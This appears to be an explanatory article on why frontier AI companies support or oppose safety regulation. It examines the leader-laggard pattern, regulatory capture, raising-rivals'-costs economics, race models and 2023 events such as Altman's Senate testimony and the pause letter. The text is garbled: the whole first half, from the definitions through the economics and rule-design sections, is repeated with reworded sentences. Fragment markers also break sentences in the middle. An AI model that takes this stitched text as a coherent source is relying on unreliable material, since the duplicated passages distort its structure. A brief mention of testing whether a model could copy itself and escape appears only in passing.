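# AI firms whose stances on safety rules break the leader-laggard pattern

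## What the pattern says and what counts as an exception

Frontier developers are the handful of companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Since 2023 they have put a lot of effort into telling governments how to regulate them. Some have asked for licences, outside testing or a legally enforced slowdown, and some have lobbied against these measures. People who watch the industry often explain this split with the leader-laggard pattern, in which the leading companies want binding safety rules because the rules hold back their rivals, and the companies behind them oppose the rules for the same reason. A binding rule is a requirement that the law enforces, as opposed to a promise that a company can later withdraw.

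Cases that fit the pattern are easy to find, and exceptions are nearly as easy. For example, Elon Musk backed California's safety bill SB 1047 in 2024 while his AI company trailed its competitors. How much such a case matters depends on what the pattern predicts, which is less clear than it seems because "AI safety regulation" covers both rules that help the leading company and rules that hurt it.

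Five developers matter most:

- OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Sam Altman runs it.
- Anthropic makes the Claude models. People who had quit OpenAI founded it in 2021, and Dario Amodei runs it.
- Google makes the Gemini models through its DeepMind division, under Demis Hassabis.
- Meta, which owns Facebook and which Mark Zuckerberg runs, made its name in AI with the Llama models, whose weights (the trained parameters) anyone could download.
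- xAI, which Musk founded in 2023, makes the Grok models.

Nvidia also comes up often in these arguments. It sells the chips that all five firms use, so it is neither a leader nor a laggard among them, and a slowdown would cost it money whichever firm was ahead.

### Who makes the claim

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), a news column from July of that year, gives perhaps the plainest version of the pattern, which is that the people with the most money and computing power are lobbying hardest for regulation. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had all just published plans for outside testing of the strongest models. Axios pointed out that their companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process. Start-ups and open-source developers mostly do not.

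Critics call this regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to suit themselves. The charge comes from both right and left. David Sacks, who has advised the Trump White House on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", and an opinion writer in the Washington Examiner quotes him with approval. *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, from the free-market R Street Institute, says that large AI firms often write their own regulation and that safety guardrails act as moats. On the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but warns against leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The exemption would let rivals coordinate on safety without breaking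 competition law. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but notes that Amodei's own company is winning that race, with two profitable quarters in a row and a stock market listing on the way.

These critics do not all mean the same thing, and one of them shows why the charge is hard to test. The Washington Examiner writer sums up Anthropic's approach as "If you can't beat your competitors, regulate them," which describes a losing company, but then finds the approach curious because many people rate Claude among the best chatbots on the market. Capture can therefore explain a leader's support for a rule, because it is protecting its lead, and also a laggard's, because it cannot compete. If both explanations are allowed, no company's support for a rule could count against the theory. The only way to avoid this is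 to determine a company's rank before looking at its stance.

The pattern is questionable even as a description. A survey on the forum LessWrong, *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* (2025), found that every US frontier company opposed strong regulation to some degree, and that they differed only over weak laws. It also found that every company except Anthropic supported preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, even without adequate federal rules to replace them. If that is right, the leaders of 2025 mostly opposed binding rules and disagreed about how much regulation to tolerate.

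Capture can also work by stopping rules. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 249 instances of what they regard as capture in 100 news articles. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest forbids it, all of which are arguments for fewer rules. The researchers say their work does not measure how much capture there is, and a sample of news stories could not do so. But their findings do make a leader that quietly kills a bill look at least as familiar as one that asks for a bill.

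Amba Kak, a former adviser to the US Federal Trade Commission, gives a different explanation in AI Now Institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash*. She thinks public fear of AI has made it untenable for chief executives to oppose every rule, so they do the next best thing, "to place yourself in the driver's seat". She says they are all doing this. If she is right, support for rules should rise and fall with public opinion among both leaders and laggards, and a company's rank should be a poor predictor of its stance.

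### How a rule can pay the company that obeys it

The economic idea behind the pattern appears in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983), a Federal Trade Commission working paper on when a company would want to raise its competitors' costs even if its own costs rose too.

They model a market with one large, low-cost company and many small ones that cannot influence the price. Each small company produces until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for, and the large company serves the remaining demand. If something raises the small companies' costs, they produce less at any given price. That leaves more customers for the large company, which can then sell the same quantity as before at a higher price. Because the quantity is the same, its profit rises even if its own costs have gone up too, as long as the price has risen by more than its average cost.

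How far the price rises depends on the market. Hold the large company's output fixed, and the setup gives:

Δp = ΔMC ÷ (1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × η))

Here Δp is the rise in price and ΔMC is the rise in the small companies' marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. How strongly customers cut back when the price rises is ε, how strongly the small companies expand when it rises is η, and the large company's market share is σ.

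Suppose a large company with half the market sells 100 units at a price of 10, with an average cost of 6, for a profit of 400. A new rule adds 2 to the small companies' marginal cost and 0.5 to the large company's average cost. With ε at 1 and η at 2, the price rises by 1, and the large company's profit rises to 450 if it still sells 100 units. If customers are three times as sensitive to price, the price rises by only 0.5 and profit stays at 400. A company that hopes to profit from a rule therefore needs customers who have few alternatives.

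Salop and Scheffman thought raising a rival's costs was a better strategy than a price war. A company that starts a price war loses money at once, hoping to make it back later, and succeeds only if the rival gives up. Raising a rival's costs can be profitable immediately, even if the rival stays in business. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may shut out rivals while costing the dominant company almost nothing. Their follow-up paper, *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1986), includes lobbying for regulation among the methods.

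One problem with applying this to AI developers is that the rivals in the 1983 model are small and take the market price as given, unlike OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A testing requirement that costs Google about as much as it costs Anthropic gives neither an edge over the other. The model's small rivals would have to be start-ups and open-source developers. So the theory explains fairly well why big developers as a group might like a rule that small ones hate, but not nearly as well why the company in first place and the company in third should disagree.

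The other problem appears in the 1986 paper. A rule that raises everyone's costs can push the price up so far that the small companies make more money too. Salop and Scheffman remark that "collusive" would sometimes be a better word than "predatory" for such conduct. In that situation the laggards should want the rule as much as the leader does. The pattern therefore needs a rule that hurts the laggards more than the leader.

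### The prediction depends on the rule

Whether a rule does that depends heavily on its design. The numbers below are invented to show the logic, and the units can stand for any amount of money.

A compliance-cost rule makes every covered developer pay for testing, reporting or audits. If the rule costs each company 1 and the leader gains 2 when a rival drops out, the leader's expected gain is 2q − 1, where q is the chance that the rival drops out. This is positive only when q is greater than one half. At a 30 percent chance, the leader expects to lose 0.4 and should oppose the rule on commercial grounds.

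A chance above one half is a demanding requirement. Google and Meta are not going to leave the field over an audit bill. A start-up might, but the leader would probably gain much less than 2 from its departure, and if it gains only 0.5, the rule loses money even when the start-up is certain to quit. The leader also benefits if a rival slows down or charges more. But the arithmetic is the same for a solid company in second place that hopes to drive out the one in fifth, so leading the race does not give a company any special reason to like this kind of rule. Its reason to like the rule depends on being able to pay and having a competitor that cannot.

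Some rules limit capability itself, and their effect on the gap between leader and laggard depends on whether they impose a ceiling or a halt. A ceiling stops anyone from going beyond a set level, so developers below it can catch up. A halt stops every developer where it stands. If the leader is six months ahead, a four-month ceiling at its present level lets the laggard narrow the gap to two months, and a six-month ceiling lets it close the gap. After a four-month halt, the gap is still six months.

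Gan (2026) puts a value on that difference in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The paper treats the race as a contest for a commercial prize in which only the differences between the labs' arrival dates count. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. Between two labs, a six-month lead therefore gives about a 61 percent chance of the prize, and a two-month lead about 54 percent. The ceiling lowers the leader's chance by seven points, and the halt leaves it unchanged. I would not lean on the exact figures, because Gan fitted the 1.08 to a hypothetical scenario. The formula also assumes that an equal delay leaves the odds unchanged. In practice, a leader who expected to pull further ahead would lose something from a halt as well.

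## What the pattern says and what counts as an exception

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. There are only a handful of them, and since 2023 they have put a lot of effort into telling governments how to regulate them. Some have asked for licences, outside testing or a legally enforced slowdown, while others have lobbied against the same measures. People who watch the industry often explain these positions by which companies are ahead. On this account, known as the leader-laggard pattern, the leading companies want binding safety rules because the rules hold back their rivals, and the companies behind oppose the rules because they would be the ones held back. A binding rule is a requirement that the law enforces, as opposed to a promise that a company can later withdraw.

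Exceptions to the leader-laggard pattern are nearly as easy to find as cases that fit it. Elon Musk, for instance, backed California's safety bill SB 1047 in 2024 while his own AI company trailed its competitors. How much such a case matters depends on what the pattern predicts, which is not obvious because "AI safety regulation" covers both rules that help the leading company and rules that hurt it.

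Five developers matter most:

- OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Sam Altman runs it.
- Anthropic makes the Claude models. People who had quit OpenAI founded it in 2021, and Dario Amodei runs it.
- Google makes the Gemini models through its DeepMind division, under Demis Hassabis.
- Meta, which owns Facebook and which Mark Zuckerberg runs, made its name in AI with the Llama models, whose weights (the trained parameters) anyone could download.
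- xAI, which Musk founded in 2023, makes the Grok models.

Nvidia also comes up often in these arguments. It sells chips to AI developers, so it is neither a leader nor a laggard among them, and a slowdown could cost it money whichever developer was ahead.

### Who makes the claim

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), a July news column, gives about the plainest version of the pattern, which is that the people with the most money and computing power are lobbying hardest for regulation. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had all just published plans for outside testing of the strongest models. Axios pointed out that their companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, which start-ups and open-source developers would find much harder.

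Critics on the right and the left call this regulatory capture, meaning that regulated firms shape the rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, who has advised the Trump White House on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", a line that an opinion writer in the Washington Examiner quotes with approval. *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, a commentary from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, describes large AI firms as frequent authors of their own regulation and safety guardrails as barriers to competitors. On the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but warns against leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption to coordinate on safety a ruse. Karpf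 (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but notes that Amodei's company is winning that race, with two profitable quarters in a row and a stock market listing on the way.

These critics do not all mean the same thing, and one of them shows why the charge of capture is hard to test. The Washington Examiner writer sums up Anthropic's approach as "If you can't beat your competitors, regulate them," which describes a losing company, but then finds the approach curious because many people rate Claude among the best chatbots on the market. Capture can explain both a leader's support for a rule (it is protecting its lead) and a laggard's (it cannot compete). If both explanations are allowed, no company's support for a rule could count against the theory. The only way to avoid this is to settle a company's rank before looking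 at its stance.

The leader-laggard pattern has problems even as a description. According to the LessWrong post *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* (2025), every US frontier company opposed strong regulation to some degree, and they differed only over weak laws. The post also reports that every company except Anthropic supported preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, even without an adequate federal law to replace them. If that is right, the leaders of 2025 mostly opposed binding rules and disagreed about how much regulation to tolerate.

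Regulatory capture can also work by stopping rules. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 249 instances of what they regard as capture in 100 news articles. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. Companies use all three to argue for fewer rules. The researchers say their work does not measure how much capture there is, and a sample of news stories could not do so. Still, the study makes a company that quietly weakens a bill seem at least as familiar as one that asks for a bill.

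Amba Kak, a former adviser to the US Federal Trade Commission, has a different explanation, which appears in AI Now Institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash*. She thinks public fear of AI has made it untenable for chief executives to oppose every rule, and says they are all doing the next best thing, which is "to place yourself in the driver's seat". If Kak is right, both leaders' and laggards' support for rules should rise and fall with public opinion, and a company's rank should matter little.

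### How a rule can pay the company that obeys it

The economic idea behind the pattern predates the AI industry. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, a 1983 working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, Salop and Scheffman asked when a company would want to raise its competitors' costs even if its own costs rose too.

The model has one large, low-cost company and many small ones that cannot influence the price. Each small company produces until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for, and the large company serves the remaining demand. If something raises the small companies' costs, they produce less at any given price, which leaves more customers for the large company. It can then sell the same quantity as before at a higher price. Even if its own costs rise too, its profit grows as long as the price rises by more than its average cost, because it earns a wider margin on the same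 quantity.

How far the price rises depends on the market. Hold the large company's output fixed, and the setup gives:

Δp = ΔMC ÷ (1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × η))

Here Δp is the rise in price and ΔMC is the rise in the small companies' marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. The symbol ε is how strongly customers cut back when the price rises, η is how strongly the small companies expand when it rises, and σ is the large company's market share.

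For example, a large company with half the market might sell 100 units at a price of 10, with an average cost of 6, for a profit of 400. A new rule adds 2 to the small companies' marginal cost and 0.5 to the large company's average cost. With ε at 1 and η at 2, the price rises by 1. The large company now earns 4.5 on each of its 100 units, and its profit rises to 450. If customers are three times as sensitive to price, the price rises by only 0.5 and the large company's profit stays at 400. A company can therefore profit this way only if its customers are not too sensitive to price.

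Salop and Scheffman thought raising a rival's costs was a better strategy than a price war. A company in a price war loses money at once in the hope of making it back later. Raising a rival's costs can pay immediately, even if the rival stays in business. They give the example of a mandatory product standard, which may shut out rivals while costing the dominant company almost nothing. Their follow-up, *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1986), includes lobbying for regulation among the methods.

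The 1983 model assumes that rivals are small and take the market price as given, which is not true of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. A testing requirement that costs Google and Anthropic about the same gives neither an edge over the other. In AI, the model's small rivals would have to be start-ups and open-source developers. The theory therefore explains fairly well why big developers as a group might like a rule that small ones hate, but it does much less to explain why the companies in first and third place should disagree.

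The other problem, which appears in the 1986 paper, is that a rule that raises everyone's costs can push the price up so far that the small companies make more money too. Salop and Scheffman remark that "collusive" would sometimes be a better word than "predatory" for such conduct. In that situation the laggards should want the rule as much as the leader does. So for the pattern to hold, the rule has to hurt the laggards more than the leader, not just be expensive.

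### The prediction depends on the rule

Whether a rule does that depends heavily on its design. The costs and gains below are invented to show the logic, and each unit can stand for any amount of money.

A compliance-cost rule makes every covered developer pay for testing, reporting or audits. For example, if the rule costs each company 1 and the leader gains 2 if a rival drops out, which has probability q, the leader expects to gain 2q − 1. This is positive only when q is greater than one half. At a 30 percent chance, the leader expects to lose 0.4 and should oppose the rule on commercial grounds.

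A chance above one half is a demanding condition. Google and Meta are not going to leave the field over audit costs. A start-up might, but the leader would probably gain much less than 2 from its departure, and if the gain is only 0.5, the leader loses money on the rule even when the start-up is certain to quit. The leader can also benefit without a rival quitting, if the rival cuts back or charges more. But the same arithmetic applies to a financially sound company in second place that hopes to drive out the one in fifth. A company's reason to favor this kind of rule therefore depends on being able to pay and having a competitor that cannot, rather than on leading the race.

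Some rules limit capability itself, and their effect on the leader's advantage depends on who has to stop. A ceiling stops anyone from going beyond a set level, so developers below it can catch up. A halt stops every developer where it stands. If a leader is six months ahead and a four-month ceiling is set at its present level, the laggard keeps working while the leader waits, and the gap is two months when the ceiling lifts. A six-month ceiling would close the gap entirely, while a four-month halt would leave it at six months.

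Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives a way to estimate that difference by treating the race as a contest for a commercial prize in which only the gaps between the labs' arrival dates matter. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a one-year lead multiplies them by about 2.5. Between two labs, a six-month lead gives about a 61 percent chance of the prize and a two-month lead about 54 percent. A ceiling that cuts the lead from six months to two therefore lowers the leader's chance by seven points, while a halt that delays both labs equally leaves it unchanged. The exact figures deserve little weight, because Gan fitted the 1.08 to a hypothetical scenario. The formula also assumes that an equal delay leaves the odds unchanged. In practice, a leader that expected to pull further ahead would lose something from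 a halt too.

People use "slowdown" for both ceilings and speed limits, which causes a lot of confusion. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) describes Amodei's newest proposal, a legal speed limit on using AI to build the next AI. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day version on itself. When Anthropic waits 14 days and nobody else does, its rivals gain up to 14 days on it, much as they would under a ceiling. If the law made everyone wait, each rival would lose the same 14 days when its turn came, and the gap would reopen. A leader that waits voluntarily loses part of its lead, and the law would restore most of that loss, so a leader who wants to be cautious has a good commercial reason to want the law, even if it doesn't want to hurt anyone.

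With disclosure rules, which make developers publish their safety plans or test results, a company's rank in the race hardly matters. Compliance might cost 0.1 for a company that already publishes these things and 1 for a company that does not, counting staff, lawyers and whatever its competitors learn. If the leader is the one that already publishes, the pattern appears to hold. If the laggard is, the pattern reverses, although neither company's rank has changed. Salop and Scheffman made the general point in 1986 that a regulation may be very cheap for one company to satisfy while its competitors' compliance costs soar.

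Restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download, work in much the same way. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies were warning Washington about the risks of powerful open models, and that Sacks and others saw potential regulatory capture. The critics have a strong economic case. A company that keeps its best models closed loses almost nothing under such a restriction, while a company that gives its models away could lose its whole business model. But the restrictions favor closed developers over open ones, so a closed developer in fourth place benefits too.

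If companies cared only about profit, then, the four designs would produce these stances:

| Rule | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance-cost rule | For it only if rivals are likely to buckle | Against it if it might buckle, otherwise as the leader |
| Ceiling | Against | For |
| Halt | For, if it mainly wants to keep its lead | Against |
| Disclosure rule | Depends on what it already publishes | Depends on what it already publishes |

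Under the pattern, the leader would support every safety rule and the laggard would oppose every one. The firms' stances come close to this only on the halt.

### What the race models add

This leaves out the danger itself. Economists have recently modeled disasters that would ruin every developer at once, and their models are relevant to who gains from slowing down.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that each choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady pace. Once the more capable company gets ahead of safety, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In one possible outcome, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the company behind always runs at full speed until it draws level. The company ahead runs up to some distance beyond safety, then waits for either safety or its rival to catch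 up. The leader is therefore the one that slows down, and it gives up its lead to do so. This is nearly the opposite of the capture story, in which the leader slows everyone else.

Whether the leader gains by slowing down depends on what the rival does after catching up. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the leader starts slightly ahead. If the rival will never slow down, a period of caution gives the leader a payoff of 0.3396, against 0.3448 for racing immediately, so it races. If the rival will also slow down once the two are level, the leader does better by being cautious first. This holds for a middle range of risk. When the risk is low enough, racing is the only stable outcome, and when it is high enough, it is no longer stable for both to race.

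Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), opens with a real exchange of this sort. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would back a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In the paper's model, once the risk is high relative to the profits from continuing, each company wants to stop if and only if the other does.

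In Gan's model of three labs at the same starting point, a lab acting alone accepts another month of delay only if the month cuts the cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger, by at least 0.083. Under a rule that binds all three, a cut of 0.0025 is enough, a ratio of about 33 to one. These figures assume a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, which is very high. At 25 percent the ratio falls to about seven. Either way, a company that races as hard as it can while asking for a law to slow everyone down is acting as the model predicts. This combination doesn't prove bad faith, though critics often treat it as proof. It doesn't prove good faith either, since a company that only wanted to freeze its lead would do the same.

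A halt would preserve a leader's lead, so a leader's support for one reveals little about its motives. The more informative cases are a leader that supports a ceiling, which would end its lead, and a laggard that supports a halt, which would keep it behind. The leader's support for a ceiling would nominally fit the leader-laggard pattern but contradict the usual explanation for it.

Leaders might also favour safety rules without any ulterior motive. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that in a race without a finishing line, a front-runner has less reason to sacrifice safety for speed the further ahead it is. If this explains leaders' support for safety rules, that support should grow with the size of the lead, and a company only a few weeks ahead should behave much like the company behind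 it.

### Measuring rank

A leader is a frontier developer that is ahead of its rivals at a given date by a stated measure, and a laggard is one that is behind. Three measures are in common use, and they sometimes rank firms differently.

Capability means how well a company's best model does on tests. It is the most direct measure of who leads, and the one that matters for ceilings and halts. But outsiders mostly test released models, while companies hold stronger ones internally, so public results lag. Fudenberg and Koh include this delay in one version of their theoretical model, where a company can gain a lead before its rival notices. A company may therefore know that it leads or trails before the public does, and may choose its stance accordingly.

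Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so ranking firms by total revenue gives a very different order from ranking them by AI revenue. AI revenue is a better guide to which firms are winning customers, but total revenue is the better measure for compliance-cost rules because it shows which firms can easily absorb the cost.

A company's computing power, meaning the chips it can use, is a better guide to where it will be in a year than to where it is now. It also determines which companies must follow some rules, because several AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

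When the measures disagree, the report should say so and treat the case as a weaker test. It must also use a company's rank on the day it took its stance, not its rank today, because leads in this industry can last only a few months.

### Grading a stance

A chief executive can praise regulation on television at no cost, and the company's lobbyists can work against it the same afternoon. Stances therefore need grading by what they cost. From weakest to strongest:

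1. A remark, such as a post on X or an answer in an interview. Zuckerberg's rejection of a slowdown in September 2026, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, reported, was a social media post.
2. A published proposal or signed open letter. It is harder to disown than a remark, but it usually binds the company to nothing.
3. A formal filing, such as a letter to lawmakers about a named bill, or registered lobbying.
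4. Money spent or a burden accepted. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both committed to giving outside evaluators office space, badges and company laptops so that they could monitor safety practices from inside.
5. A lawsuit to defend a law or strike it down.

The last three count as costly stances. Where a company's remarks conflict with its costly stances, the costly stances should prevail. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' lobbying, records that OpenAI pressed EU officials in 2023 to weaken parts of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Altman asked the US Congress for licensing that same year, and anyone who went only by what he said there would have classified OpenAI as a plain supporter of binding rules.

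The ranking is rough. Promising to admit evaluators is easier than admitting them, and a lawsuit is a small expense for a company worth hundreds of billions. The grades distinguish talk from action better than they distinguish one action from another.

Two kinds of stance are easy to misread. A company that backs preempting state rules without a federal rule of similar strength opposes those state rules, even if it says it wants national standards. Companies also often change their stance when lawmakers change a bill's text. The Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic first raised concerns about SB 1047 and then, after amendments, told California's governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Both stances were genuine responses to different versions of the bill.

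### The test for an exception

An exception is a stance on a particular rule that is the opposite of what the pattern predicts from the company's rank at that date. To call something an exception, one needs five facts:

- **Firm:** which company took the stance, and whether the company itself acted or only its chief executive spoke.
- **Date:** when it did so.
- **Rank:** whether it was ahead or behind on that date, and by which measure.
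- **Rule:** which rule, in which version, and whether it works as a compliance-cost rule, a ceiling, a halt or a disclosure rule.
- **Stance:** for or against, and how costly.

A leader that opposes a binding rule is an exception, and so is a laggard that supports one. How much an exception shows depends on the type of rule. A laggard that supports a ceiling breaks the pattern, but the ceiling is also good for its profits, so the case doesn't count against the idea that firms follow their commercial interests. A laggard that supports a halt is evidence against both the pattern and that idea. Musk's support for SB 1047, a compliance-cost rule, is a real exception because xAI was behind on capability in August 2024. The evidence for it, a post on X, is of the weakest grade.

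## 2023: calls for licences and for a pause

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman urged a US Senate subcommittee to set up a licensing system for the most powerful AI models. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". OpenAI was well ahead at the time, having launched ChatGPT the previous November, and its GPT-4, released in March, was the strongest model the public could use. The market leader was asking for a rule that weaker companies might struggle to satisfy, and the hearing probably did more than any other event to popularise the leader-laggard pattern.

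Other events that year contradicted the pattern. OpenAI lobbied for lighter rules in Europe, and Elon Musk, whose new AI company had no model, signed a call for a six-month pause in the AI race.

### What Altman asked for

Altman gave the clearest version of the plan at the hearing when Senator John Kennedy asked for two or three reforms in plain English (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He proposed an agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke the licence of any company that failed to comply. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before release, including one for whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Independent experts would audit the results, so that nobody had to rely on the company or the agency alone.

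Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the threshold for requiring a licence would be. Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing power that went into a model, but he preferred to define the threshold by what the model could do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Start-ups, researchers and open-source developers below the threshold would work under lighter rules. He told Senator Peter Welch that "the regulatory pressure should be on us", on Google and on the few others in the lead.

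Altman (2023) was more cautious in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, where he suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" above a threshold. Registration could be a much lighter burden than licensing, since a company would only have to tell the government what it is building, not wait for permission.

### The charge that OpenAI was shutting the door

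Critics suspected that the market leader wanted to keep out competitors. Goldman (2024) recalled in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that many people distrusted Altman's plea and some feared regulatory capture. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman, warned at the hearing of rules with "so much burden that only the big players can do it". But Marcus also wanted a new agency, with a safety review before release like the one for new drugs, so he was warning against a badly designed system rather than licensing as such.

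Altman's plan only partly fits the charge, because the theory of raising rivals' costs is about burdening small companies, which he proposed to spare. GeekWire (2023) reported that he wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI and its investor Microsoft.

However, a start-up would reach the threshold and lose its exemption just as it became a serious competitor, and would then need the agency's permission to go on. OpenAI had already spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before release, with help from outside experts, so it would have found the tests easier than a newcomer would. Altman also told Senator Cory Booker that having few companies at the leading edge had benefits, because the government would have fewer to watch, although he wanted enough of them to give consumers a choice.

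A licence is also riskier for the leader than an audit bill. The leader reaches each new level of capability first, so it would usually be the first to apply. If the agency refused, the leader would have to wait while its rivals caught up. A strict regulator could therefore turn licensing from a rule that adds compliance costs into a limit on capability. Altman seemed to accept this risk, at least in principle, when he agreed with Senator Lindsey Graham's suggestion that an agency should be able to take a company out of business.

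Altman's testimony had few consequences for OpenAI. Congress held more hearings but, as Goldman reported, mostly gave up on acting before the 2024 elections, so it never became clear whether the company would have backed a real licensing bill. Its later record suggests it would not have. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and Fortune (2025) reported that by May 2025 Altman was asking for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

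### OpenAI in Brussels

Five weeks after the hearing, TIME published Perrigo's (2023) *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, which revealed that the company had pressed European officials for lighter rules. Perrigo had obtained the European Commission's records through freedom of information requests.

The dispute was about the label "high risk" in the EU's AI Act, which was still a draft. Systems with that label face strict requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight. OpenAI feared that the label would apply by default to general-purpose models, which people can use for almost anything. Its staff raised the issue with Commission officials in June 2022, and that September the company sent a seven-page white paper arguing that "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". (GPT-3 was the precursor to ChatGPT.)

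In the white paper, OpenAI also asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have classified any AI as high risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. The company argued that a duty to label AI content would be enough. It asked for exceptions in hiring and teaching, so that drafting a job description or an exam question would not count as high risk. It also wanted to be able to update a model quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment first.

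The text that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 gave OpenAI much of what it wanted. It left out the amendment and put "foundation models", meaning powerful models trained on large amounts of data, in a separate category with fewer duties. Their developers had to assess risks, prevent illegal content and disclose whether they had trained on copyrighted material. An OpenAI spokesperson told TIME that the company had supported the separate category. Daniel Leufer, of the digital rights group Access Now, argued that OpenAI boasted to politicians about its safety measures but refused when anyone proposed making them the legal minimum.

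The dates make this look a little less hypocritical. OpenAI sent the white paper eight months before Altman testified and two months before it launched ChatGPT. OpenAI is also harder to rank at that point, because Google had a very large model, PaLM, that the public could not use. The main sign of resistance after the hearing came in late May, when Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the remark.

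The two positions are also easier to reconcile than they seem. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". He meant it for the approach to artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work. The European rules would have covered products that OpenAI was already selling. The company therefore favored strict rules for models that nobody had built and light rules for the ones that earned it money. Someone who thinks the worst dangers lie ahead could sincerely hold that view, but it also does very little to restrict a leader's current business.

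Whatever the motive, the lobbying in Brussels doesn't fit the pattern. Google and Microsoft wanted the same relief, and argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that put AI to risky uses rather than on those that build general-purpose models. Some of the companies best able to afford compliance were therefore trying to avoid it. They did so through formal lobbying, which is better evidence of a company's position than testimony. Their behavior makes commercial sense, since the strict rule was unlikely to drive any of them out of the market.

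### The pause letter and the founding of xAI

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter dated 22 March, eight days after the release of GPT-4. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. They quoted OpenAI's statement that developers might at some point need to limit the growth of computing power, and said that point had come. Musk was among more than 1,100 signatories by 29 March, according to Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*.

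Musk already had an AI company by then. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a record from Nevada's online business portal, gives 9 March 2023 as the formation date of X.AI Corp., thirteen days before the date on the letter. Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* reported that Musk was its sole director. He did not announce the company, and the press first reported the filing on 14 April. Dawn's *Elon Musk forms artificial intelligence company* (2023) also reported that he had bought thousands of expensive processors. The company launched publicly as xAI on 12 July. Some later accounts reverse the order, including Lopatto and Robertson's (2026) coverage of the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which puts his signature shortly before the incorporation.

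Critics said Musk wanted time to catch up. In a court filing in the same lawsuit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the effect of a moratorium "would have been to stall OpenAI while all others, most notably Musk, caught up". OpenAI was Musk's rival and his opponent in court, so the filing is weak evidence of his motives, but it was right about the effect. The pause covered only training beyond GPT-4, and the signatories stressed that they did not mean a pause on AI development in general. A company with no model could have spent all six months hiring, buying chips and training models up to GPT-4's level. When xAI released its first Grok model in November 2023, it was still weaker than GPT-4, so a pause that ended in September would probably not have delayed it at all.

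OpenAI had much more to lose. Rivals took about a year to match GPT-4, so a six-month ceiling could have cut its lead from roughly twelve months to six. By Gan's formula, that cut lowers the leader's chance of beating a single rival from about 72 percent to 61 percent. The actual loss might have been smaller, because Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5.

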